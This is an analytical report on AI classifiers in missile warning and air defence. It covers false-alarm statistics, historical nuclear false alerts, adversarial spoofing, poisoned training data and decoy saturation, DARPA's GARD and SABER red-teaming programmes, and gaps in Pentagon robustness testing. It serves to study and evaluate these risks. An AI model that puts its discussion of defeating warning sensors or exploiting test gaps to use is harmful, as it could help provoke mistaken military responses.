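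The second type is research on fusion. Several studies by people connected to the Chinese military use machine learning to combine measurements from many sensors into a single judgement about a missile. Richter and Tom argue that such a judgement can make it hard to trace a warning to individual sensors. An operator who sees one high confidence score may not know whether the radar confirmed the launch or the infrared data outweighed the radar. Zhou and colleagues' tests on models for cars show that a fused output can depend mostly on one input, but nobody has published a similar test on missile-warning software.

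Human control over nuclear launches is a different safeguard from using several sensors, since a person can approve a launch on the basis of one sensor. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should stay involved in decisions on nuclear use.

Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy makes high confidence difficult. Their case rests partly on what Chinese journals don't discuss, which is weak evidence about secret procedures. The American instruction, dated 2011, became public only in 2018, and only because the Nautilus Institute requested it under a freedom-of-information law. Research papers show what interests engineers, which may differ from what operators use. The evidence supports concern about the direction of Chinese research better than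 it supports a conclusion about current practice.

Richter and Tom say they would revise their view if they saw signs that fused results play only an advisory role, or that separate algorithms assess each type of sensor. The same criteria would suit the Pentagon's planned fusion software. A designer can keep the speed of fusion and still show the operator a separate result for each sensor, provided that separately trained models produce those results and the operator has time to read them.

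## What does a false classification cost?

Whoever receives an alarm can mistakenly act when there is no threat or do nothing when there is one. In consumer software, both mistakes are usually small, frequent and reversible. A spam filter may hide a genuine message, but the recipient can move it back, and the developer can use the correction to improve the filter. A military mistake may be rare, but it can kill people.

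This contrast has exceptions. The Uber crash was fatal, while a soldier who sends a drone to look at what turns out to be a bird loses a few minutes. The harm depends on how people act on the classification, so the same alarm may be enough evidence for a minor precaution but far too little for an attack.

### When to act on an alarm

Let p be the probability that the threat is real. C_FA is the extra cost of acting on a false alarm, compared with correctly doing nothing, and C_M is the extra cost of a miss, compared with acting in time. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)·C_FA, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p·C_M. Acting is therefore the better choice when

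p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The table applies the rule to invented severity values, with the less severe error in each row set to 1.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an email to the spam folder | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Send someone to check a possible drone | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
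| Fire an expensive interceptor at the drone | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Start bomber engines on a missile warning | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Launch nuclear missiles on a missile warning | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

The spam threshold is high because losing a genuine email is worse than deleting an unwanted one by hand. The interceptor row assumes a $500,000 interceptor and a drone that would do $1.5 million of damage if it were armed. Firing at a decoy wastes $500,000, and holding fire against an armed drone loses $1 million more than firing would. With Ukraine's $2,500 interceptor drone, the threshold falls from 33 percent to about 0.17 percent. If the object might be a friendly aircraft with a crew, a false alarm is much worse and the threshold rises steeply.

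A missile warning can justify starting a bomber's engines at a low probability of attack, but launching nuclear missiles only at a very high one. Starting the engines does little harm, and the crew can shut them down again. Launching the missiles by mistake would start a nuclear war. Launching them in response to a real attack would not stop the incoming warheads, so waiting sacrifices only what the attack destroys before anyone can use it. A government that expects to lose nearly all its forces in a first strike will consider waiting more harmful. If it judges a mistaken launch only ten times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, its threshold for launching falls to a 91 percent probability that the attack is real.

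### Why most alarms about a rare attack are false

The probability p depends on how often attacks happen as well as on how good the sensors are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system examines N = 1,000 harmless events a year and raises a false alarm on a share f = 0.1 percent of them. Suppose also that real attacks come at a rate of R = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years, and that the system detects a share d = 99 percent of them. The probability that an alarm is real is then

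p = R·d / (R·d + N·f) = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 1) ≈ 0.001.

About one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the system judges 99.9 percent of harmless events correctly. At the costs in the table, that is enough to justify starting engines but far too little to justify a launch. Better detection hardly helps, because even raising d to 100 percent leaves p at about 0.001. The designers would have to cut the false-alarm probability to about one in a million to make an alarm as likely to be true as false, and they would then have to prove that they had done so.

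A missile warning system may realistically have to evaluate on the order of a thousand events a year. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counts the conferences that American command posts held to evaluate unusual data. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. Some of the routine conferences followed changes to the sensors, so the routine counts overstate the number of outside events.

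Only four warnings in those eighteen months led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference that brought in senior officers. None led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. Two of the four came from real objects. In one case, a radar mistook a decaying rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. In the other, in March 1980, one of four Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise produced an unusual "threat fan", the area where a missile might land. The other two warnings came from faults in the computer system.

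The senators call it a continuing problem to keep the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overloading the system with irrelevant detections.

### Four nuclear false warnings

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, explains that software simulating an attack had passed from a computer test into the live warning display. The same data appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. The alert ended because the other warning systems showed no launches.

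NORAD's commander later conceded that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, attributes the system's wider shortcomings to poor management and inadequate computers. It also describes the separate software-testing site that NORAD built after the failure so that test data could no longer reach the live system.

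The best-known story about these alerts has an uncertain date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call at 3 a.m. about an attack by 2,200 missiles, and was a minute from calling the president when another call reported a false alarm. The National Security Archive, following Robert Gates's memoirs, places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. Gates attributes the alarm to a misplaced exercise tape, which fits November, but the hour of the call fits June better, since Hart and Goldwater time the start of that alert at 2:26 a.m.

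The June alert began when a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the communications equipment changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, SAC ordered its crews to start their engines in less than two minutes.

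According to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers soon concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors themselves showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure for a threat assessment conference was already under way. NORAD installed a program to catch the fault, but it missed the fault on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

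Investigators blamed the chip, although the Archive notes that it did not fail again in tests. NORAD made a more useful repair that did not depend on finding the cause. It removed the missile count from the test message, and SAC's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors. According to GAO, NORAD had addressed the known problems by 1985, but false events had not stopped.

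On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles, one after another. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Radar operators had registered nothing, and he doubted that a real target could have passed the system's 28 or 29 checks so easily. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that he also knew an American attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles. He reported a malfunction. In *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017), Petrov said that a six-month investigation had traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds.

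Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 that night. Given the costs in the table, that is far below the threshold for launching but far above the threshold for a precaution. Reporting a malfunction was therefore a gamble if his report alone determined whether anyone else would prepare, though it probably didn't. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Korducki interviewed, says that alerts went up the chain automatically, that Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch, and that the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The BBC instead describes a protocol of retaliating on warning. Podvig's account is more specific about the steps involved, but neither account was tested by a real attack.

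On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It resembled an American Trident missile, and the computers classified it as a weapon. The Norwegian and American scientists had notified about thirty countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the radar crews, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

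Accounts differ on how close this came to war. According to EUCOM's history page, Russia almost launched an attack, and President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts from both sides, including Podvig's. Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at three out of ten. Russian officials had reasons to exaggerate, since a working briefcase reminded the West of Russia's power and helped the warning forces resist a reorganisation. The accounts agree much more closely that the failure was a missing message.

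Two of the four were computer faults, one was a reflection and one was a harmless rocket that the radar had measured correctly. None was an adversarial attack on a neural network. In all four, people had a source of information that the error had not affected, and several steps separated the warning from a launch.

### Aircraft that crews took for enemies

Air-defence crews often have much less time and fewer people to overrule them. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American fighters in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the second missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise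 missile. The Houthis had been firing such missiles at the same group of ships.

The Navy's investigation blamed the captain's poor awareness of the situation, along with rushed training, equipment failures and miscommunication. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. In its own summary, the Navy stressed the need to keep investing in its people.

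The cost rule helps explain why crews err in this direction. If losing the ship would be ten times as bad as losing one aircraft, a crew following the rule would fire whenever the probability that the object is hostile exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. It would therefore fire even if it were 90 percent sure the object was friendly. The rule is flawed because it allows only two choices, firing or holding fire. A crew may also be able to call the aircraft, ask another ship or wait a few seconds, and checking is nearly always worthwhile when it adds little risk and the answer could change the decision. An incoming missile limits how long a crew can check, and poor communication makes checking less useful.

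Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Shuster describes the shooting as a mistake. It could not be undone once the missile hit, and the Soviet procedures for confirming a nuclear attack did not apply to it.

Such errors still happen between allies with modern equipment. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti friendly fire brought down an American pilot about a month before a missile hit his jet over Iran. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft.

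### What an adversary changes

In the base-rate example, harmless events cause one false alarm a year. That rate depends on nature and the equipment, and the defender can estimate it from experience. An adversary can choose when false alarms happen, how often, and what they look like.

A false alarm can be the attacker's aim. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative study, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. Some worried that an opponent could feed a president false information to provoke a mistaken retaliation, or to make the president doubt a report of a real attack. A state would have little reason to provoke retaliation unless it expected someone else to be blamed. Creating doubt makes more sense for a state that is planning an attack. Shaw and colleagues report a range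 of opinions, not a consensus, and cite no case in which anyone has tried either.

An opponent can also time a false alarm for a crisis, when people expect an attack. Suppose the illustrative system requires two independent sensors to agree, each with the same 0.1 percent false-alarm probability. In peacetime, with one attack per thousand years, about half of joint alarms are real. If the danger of attack rises a hundredfold in a crisis, 99 percent of them are real, which would be enough for a government with a 91 percent threshold to launch.

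The 99 percent covers only accidental errors. If an opponent could deceive both sensors at once, the defender would need to add the probability that someone is staging the alarm, which also rises in a crisis. Even accidental alarms are more dangerous in a crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan of Stanford University argues that the alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

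Operators learn to ignore a system that repeatedly gives false alarms. In his memo to Carter, Brown worried that after so many of them people might disregard a real one. After the November 1979 alert, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about handling such events. An opponent could produce the same effect by causing false alarms on purpose, though neither man had this in mind.

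The effect can occur even when operators are alert and careful. Suppose an air-defence unit detects 50 armed drones and 50 harmless objects in a month and can't tell them apart. Half of its alarms are real, which is above the 33 percent threshold for a $500,000 interceptor, so it fires. The attacker then adds 400 decoys. Only 10 percent of the alarms are now real, and firing at all 500 objects would cost $250 million to prevent $75 million of damage. Counting only money, the unit should stop firing, and all 50 armed drones get through. At less than $10,000 each, the decoys cost the attacker less than $4 million. With a $2,500 interceptor, the unit should keep firing, since 10 percent is far above the threshold of 0.17 percent.

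An intelligent opponent also weakens the clues that exposed past errors. In June 1980 the numbers on the displays were random and inconsistent, and in 1983 five missiles were too few for a plausible attack. Someone designing a deception would know about these oddities from public accounts and avoid them. The remaining clue is an independent sensor that detects no attack. That clue was decisive in 1980 because the fault lay downstream of the sensors, but a spoofing attack starts at the sensors and could remove it too.

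Hart and Goldwater found that controllers were good at recognising erroneous data, but asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack if stray data had preceded it. The question matters even more if an adversary can cause harmless-looking faults, because they would want to cause one and then attack while everyone was searching for a broken component.

### Would AI make warning more reliable?

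The argument for AI starts with reducing false alarms. If a better classifier cut them tenfold, the illustrative system would raise one every ten years instead of one every year, and the probability that an alarm was real would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. Operators would have fewer false alarms to dismiss and less reason to become complacent. Shaw and colleagues list greater confidence in warning among the opportunities their experts saw in new technology.

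Past false alarms only partly support this argument. A better classifier would not have prevented the alerts of November 1979 or June 1980, which did not come from classifying sensor data. It might have recognised the sunlight in 1983 if its designers had trained it on similar reflections. The 1995 rocket flew like a Trident, so a network given the same radar track could easily have made the same mistake. A reliable way to pass the Norwegian notice to the radar crews would have helped more than better software.

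*Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the German digital research institute bidt, makes the opposing argument that warning data are vague and incomplete and that staff will have almost no time to check the machine, so they can only believe its output. Its counterexample is Petrov, who weighed the political situation and disbelieved an alert that had passed every prescribed check.

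A more accurate classifier may not reduce the number of false alarms that people believe, because they may also doubt it less. Suppose that operators now see one false alarm a year and wrongly believe one in a hundred, which gives an average of one believed false alarm per century. If a better classifier produces one false alarm every ten years, but its record leads people to believe one in ten, the average is still one per century. These numbers are invented, but they show that anyone estimating the risk would need to measure both how often false alarms occur and how often people believe them. If people kept checking as carefully as before, the better classifier would reduce believed false alarms tenfold, to one per thousand years.

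Time pressure makes careful checking harder. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a commentary published in June 2026, puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and deciding on a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. It argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to under 10 minutes because they get much closer before anyone detects them. Faster software might recover some of that time, but this would help only if people used it to check the warning.

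According to the same commentary, any government is unlikely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Its reasons include the difficulty of making AI withstand manipulated inputs, the lack of data from nuclear wars, and the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop. It adds that militaries have little use for AI in nuclear targeting because the targets are large and mostly chosen in advance, and that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

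These are good reasons to expect people to keep the launch decision, but they apply much less to warning. Warning systems have to pick out a rare missile launch from many harmless events, such as forest fires, reflections and scientific rockets, and according to the commentary, militaries do want AI for that kind of problem. The Pentagon's September 2026 call for software to fuse missile-warning data and the Chinese research on fusion also suggest that militaries want AI for warning. A president could keep full control of the launch decision and still depend on a classifier when forming the belief that an attack was under way.

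Shaw and colleagues' main criticism of the human-in-the-loop principle is that technology can corrupt the information on which the human decides. They consider the principle possibly necessary but insufficient. One of their experts worried that a language model could produce a detailed, polished report within seconds, and that a president who had never rehearsed such a decision might assume experienced officers had already judged the evidence in it.

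## How is the robustness of military classifiers tested today?

Most public evidence on robustness comes from laboratory tests of how often a classifier errs when an attacker can change its input slightly. The US military has hired companies to attack complete vehicles and drones in field exercises, but it has published no results. Its testing rules mention adversarial attacks but largely let testers decide whether to try them.

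### The usual academic test

A researcher trains a classifier on part of a public data set and records its accuracy on the rest. The researcher then sets a limit ε on the size of a change, attacks each test example within that limit, and records the accuracy again. For n test examples, where y_i is the correct label of x_i, the accuracy under attack is

A(ε) = (1/n) · Σ min [f(x_i + r) = y_i], taking the minimum over all r with ‖r‖ < ε.

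The square bracket is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an example counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested their small radar networks this way on the MSTAR data set. The test takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and works well for comparing two defences on the same data.

Trying every allowed change to an input is impractical for a large network, so researchers usually search for changes that fool it and count the failures. If the search fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images, the researcher reports 60 percent accuracy under attack. But if a better search would have fooled it on 30 more, the true figure is at most 30 percent. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is. So does a small ε, the limit on the size of the change, because an opponent has no reason to stay within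 it.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger by assuming the attacker has more access than is realistic. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals for its red-teaming programme, notes that earlier studies often assume full access to a model's weights and inputs, without addressing how an attacker would get the weights or how the altered signal would reach the model. They also work on single stored examples, whereas on a battlefield the sensor and its target move, light and weather change, and the sensor's own processing alters the data. DARPA concludes that earlier work gives "a large upper bound" on what attacks can do, and that nobody knows whether they reach it in practice.

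That conclusion holds only for the attacks the studies included. A pattern that works in a digital test will usually do worse outdoors, as RAND's drone trial found. But such tests don't measure what an opponent could do by corrupting the next batch of training data or breaking into the computer that runs the model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a slide presentation by the programme's manager, marks eight points where an attacker could interfere with a drone's software, from the scenes in its training data to the feed it receives in use. Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has been "overly focused on the model".

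Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make the same criticism of generative AI testing in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that most red teams look for flaws in individual models and neglect problems that arise when models, users and environments interact.

### GARD, the earlier programme

Before SABER, DARPA looked for defences through a programme called Guaranteed AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). An article in Communications of the ACM, written while GARD was running, describes a plan to test different defences in regular challenges. In one approach, a system would compare data from several sensors with each other and with what is known about the real world, which makes spoofing harder.

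Siegelman thought the weakness was built into deep learning, because developers train all deep networks by the same basic method, however they arrange the layers. Draper, by contrast, said that nothing had yet happened to give him nightmares, and that GARD was trying to keep it that way.

Despite the reference to guarantees in the programme's name, Draper expected no "silver bullet" but hoped at least to make the systems very difficult to fool. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, who had helped to show in 2013 how to attack such models, wanted a guarantee like the one encryption offers, an estimate of how long a system can withstand attack. He said the field was very far from having one.

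### An attacking team in the field

DARPA's SABER programme aims to build an exemplary "red team", a group that plays the opponent to find weaknesses. DARPA told prospective bidders that the programme would cover assessing vulnerabilities but not defence, although the team would share its findings with the owners of the test systems.

The Pentagon's procedure for testing cybersecurity ends with an assessment by a team acting as the adversary. Bastian told the bidders in March 2025 that no equivalent existed for AI. He said that the department had no suitable testing ground and that no organisation in it had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. He had a reason to stress the gap, because he was asking companies to help fill it.

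Owners of existing military systems lend them for the exercises. Companies develop attack techniques, and a government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. DARPA chose two quite different test systems, hoping methods that work on both will also work on others.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Test system | Self-driving ground vehicle | Self-flying drone with rotors |
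| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Optical, possibly thermal |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed towards a goal | Share of missions completed |
| Experiments | Four in nine months | Four in nine months |

Each experiment lasts at least seven days. The red team will work at all four levels of access, from white-box to hidden-box, which could show how much each level helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried to measure this with tiny photographs, but a real vehicle would give much better evidence. However, the call for proposals rules out giving the team passwords or model weights before an attack. The public documents don't explain how that fits with white-box trials.

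DARPA expects the red team to consider effects on several sensors, so fooling only the camera may achieve little. The exercises also cover model retraining. DARPA will test poisoned data pipelines but doesn't promise that a system's owners will train on the red team's data, which is realistic because an actual opponent would have no such promise. The team will also vary how noticeable its attacks are, and its results will depend partly on whether it worsens the human supervisor's decisions.

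In this exercise, an attack counts only if it acts on the AI components, so breaking into a vehicle and taking over the steering directly is outside the rules. This keeps the exercise focused on AI, but a real opponent would choose whichever method was easiest. The results therefore won't show whether attacking the AI is more attractive than jamming the vehicle or shooting at it.

Neither exercise tests an early-warning system. The ground vehicle uses its radar to detect nearby obstacles as it drives, and it can slow down when the readings are uncertain. Warning radars and satellites look for rare events at great distances. Their worst error may be to report an attack that isn't happening, which average speed and mission success don't measure.

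### Scoring the red team

DARPA measures the programme by the effectiveness of the red team, which it defines as

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise. DARPA wants the score to exceed that of the first experiment by 10 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth.

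Suppose the weights are equal and the first attack leaves a vehicle at 80 percent of its normal speed, with T and C both at 0.5. The score is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the final target is 2.33. The team could reach the target by slowing the vehicle to 29 percent of normal speed without changing the time or cost, or by leaving it at 80 percent and roughly halving both. These results would mean very different things to the vehicle's owner, so the score is of little use without its three parts.

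Bastian calls the inverse of the score, 1/ARTE, a proxy for operational security risk, but it falls as attacks become more damaging, quicker or cheaper, so it would be a better proxy for safety. Even then, it would reflect only one red team's results against one system, and a more skilled opponent might do better.

### Since the contracts of 2026

DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. HigherGov, a website that tracks US government contracts, lists an award worth up to $4.7 million over two years and says DARPA received 51 bids. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attack techniques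 and take part in field tests.

The headline about BAE Systems and part of Kitware's announcement suggest that the companies will build protection, which conflicts with DARPA's account of the programme. Kitware also describes its work as finding weaknesses that might otherwise stay hidden until a system is in use, which fits DARPA's account better.

If the programme began in February 2026 and kept to its published schedule, three of the four ground-vehicle experiments were due by the end of November 2026. The fourth would follow in February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. No results are public, but this is not evidence of how the attacks performed, because DARPA must approve any publication and participants need a security clearance.

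DARPA still stated on its programme page in January 2026 that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and the public record since then doesn't contradict it. The nearest cases are the striped trucks and tyre-covered bombers in the war in Ukraine, but nobody has published a measurement of their effect on a weapon's software. Hu and colleagues did measure an effect in an outdoor infrared trial, but the target was a person a few metres from a single camera.

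The statement may no longer be true inside the programme, since SABER's exercises are meant to produce this kind of demonstration. Ukrainian and Russian forces may also have evidence they have not made public. The statement is therefore reliable only as a description of public knowledge up to 2026.

### What the official guidance asks for

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives testers a common vocabulary for attacks and for ways to limit the damage. It classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so a tester can describe precisely which attacker a system faced. It doesn't set a pass mark or require anyone to run a test.

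The main American rules for realistic testing are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). They apply to AI-enabled systems that the department acquires, expressly including missile defence. They focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most of the classifiers in the studies above do. They exclude reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

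The manual requires testers to use an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set must share no examples with the data used for training and earlier tests, and it must include unfamiliar conditions. This guards against developers tuning a model to its test. Excluding repeated examples would not be enough, because vehicle images in MSTAR and sonar clips in ShipsEar can share a background without being identical. Testing in unfamiliar conditions could expose that problem if the testers choose conditions that differ from those in the earlier data.

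The rules on adversarial attacks are looser. The manual lists robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what testers can measure in a model, and model tests "may include" performance under adversarial attack. Once the model is part of a complete system, testers must evaluate the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities, but the manual doesn't specify how strong an attacker to assume. A test team could therefore follow these provisions and still try only weak attacks.

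Independent data can't replace an attack. Suppose that a classifier fails on one in a million of the inputs that occur naturally. The probability that a random test set of 10,000 examples contains at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01.

In 99 tests out of 100, the tester would see no failure. An opponent who can find and produce an input that triggers the failure could cause it on purpose, so its natural rarity gives no protection.

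The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on testing during development. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they are sensitive to small changes in input, are opaque and depend in complex ways on their training data. Frequent updates add to the difficulty, since a result for one version may not hold for the next.

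The Department of Defense recommends involving testers from the start and checking early that each requirement can be tested. It also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For a classifier, a proof could establish that no change smaller than ε alters the label of a given image. This would rule out changes that a search might have missed. But the proof covers only changes that fit its mathematical description, and a reflector or a coat of paint may cause one that does not.

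The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no new version of the guidebook between February 2025 and April 2026, and no replacement for the December 2024 instruction on which the manual is based.

### What secrecy hides

Some of the secrecy is necessary. If developers saw the independent test data, they could train for it, and an opponent who saw a list of failures would know what to try. In SABER, the companies' work can be classified up to SECRET, and even the guide to what is classified goes only to eligible organisations that request it.

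As a result, outsiders can read the rules but can't see how testers apply them. They don't know which attacks testers used against a classifier, what access the attackers had or what error rate the department accepted. The manual also lets the Pentagon's director of operational testing approve exceptions for systems that the director's office oversees. An outsider who learns that a classifier "passed" therefore can't tell whether a skilled red team ever attacked it.

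People inside the government are best placed to find out how robust military classifiers are. DARPA names the Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command among the organisations that should adopt the methods of its SABER programme. They could use what they learn to set stricter tests without making it public, so an opponent would learn less about the classifiers' weak points. Secrecy also means that researchers outside the programme will keep working with MSTAR and similar public data, and can't check whether their results hold for the systems armed forces use.

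## What evaluation would be adequate for early warning?

An adequate evaluation needs evidence of both how often a warning system errs on its own and how easily an opponent can make it err. Ordinary operation gradually provides evidence of the first but very little of the second.

### Thirty years without a false alarm

Suppose that false alarms occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT). After T quiet years, the highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which so quiet a record would occur only 5 percent of the time. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

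λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

After ten years of testing without a false alarm, the 95 percent upper bound on the false alarm rate is 0.3 a year, so the system could still average one every three or four years. If one false alarm occurs during the test, it takes much longer to reach the same bound.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Years needed with no false alarm | Years needed with one |
|---|---|---|
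| Fewer than one false alarm a year | 3 | 4.7 |
| Fewer than one a decade | 30 | 47 |
| Fewer than one a century | 300 | 474 |

Several copies of a system can gather evidence faster. Ten identical radars collect 30 years of experience in three years, which supports a claim about each radar but not the same claim about the network. If each radar raises one false alarm a decade, the network raises about one a year.

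Self-driving cars pose the same problem. In separate work, RAND concluded that they would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. This would take existing test fleets tens and sometimes hundreds of years. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a failure, which matches the 3/T rule.

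To estimate the miss rate, the tester counts launches instead of years. To show that a system detects at least 99 percent of launches, the tester needs to see it detect about 300 in a row. Warning satellites can observe enough test flights and space launches to reach this number. But an attacking state would choose its own missiles, launch sites and flight paths, and these may differ from the ones in the test.

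These calculations assume that each year is an independent trial. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens if the assessor doubts this. At first, each error-free result raised the lowest confidence that the evidence could justify. After a long enough error-free run, that confidence began to fall and eventually approached zero. It fell because errors may cluster in particular conditions, and a very long error-free run could mean only that those conditions haven't come up. The Soviet satellite system that mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983 could have had a perfect record until the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up.

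### What other evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system's error rate before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. The calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate, and updates it with the test results. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that prior information is especially valuable when a test has produced no failures, because the standard priors for expressing ignorance can give conflicting answers. After 30 years without a false alarm, for example, one common prior of this kind gives an upper bound of one false alarm in 10 years, and another gives one in about 16.

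They also warn that deliberate pessimism can backfire in later calculations. Suppose real attacks come once in a thousand years and the best estimate of the false-alarm rate is one in 60 years. An alarm then has a 5.7 percent chance of being real. If a cautious analyst instead uses the upper bound of one false alarm in 10 years, the chance falls to 1 percent, which makes a real attack easier to dismiss.

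Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a method that needs only a little prior knowledge. Suppose that, before any operational test, engineers are confident to degree θ that the error rate is no higher than a strict target ε. After T years without an error, the least confidence they can have that the rate is below a looser limit p is approximately

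C = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)).

The formula assigns all the remaining doubt to a rate just above p, the worst case that a record without false alarms doesn't rule out. If the limit p is one false alarm a decade and the target is one a century, engineers who are 50 percent sure of meeting the target need about 33 years without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate is within the limit. Engineers who are 90 percent sure need only about eight.

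The saving depends on whether the 90 percent is justified. The researchers suggest basing that figure on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be sound. That is feasible for simple conventional software with a long history, but they note that engineers still can't prove that a design for learned software is correct.

Simulation can provide some of the missing confidence. By 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Testers could likewise run a warning system through a century of simulated harmless events in days. But a simulator contains only what its designers thought of, so if they overlooked sunlight on high clouds, the test would omit it. Simulated years can stand in for real ones only if someone has shown that the system makes errors about as often in the simulator as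 in service.

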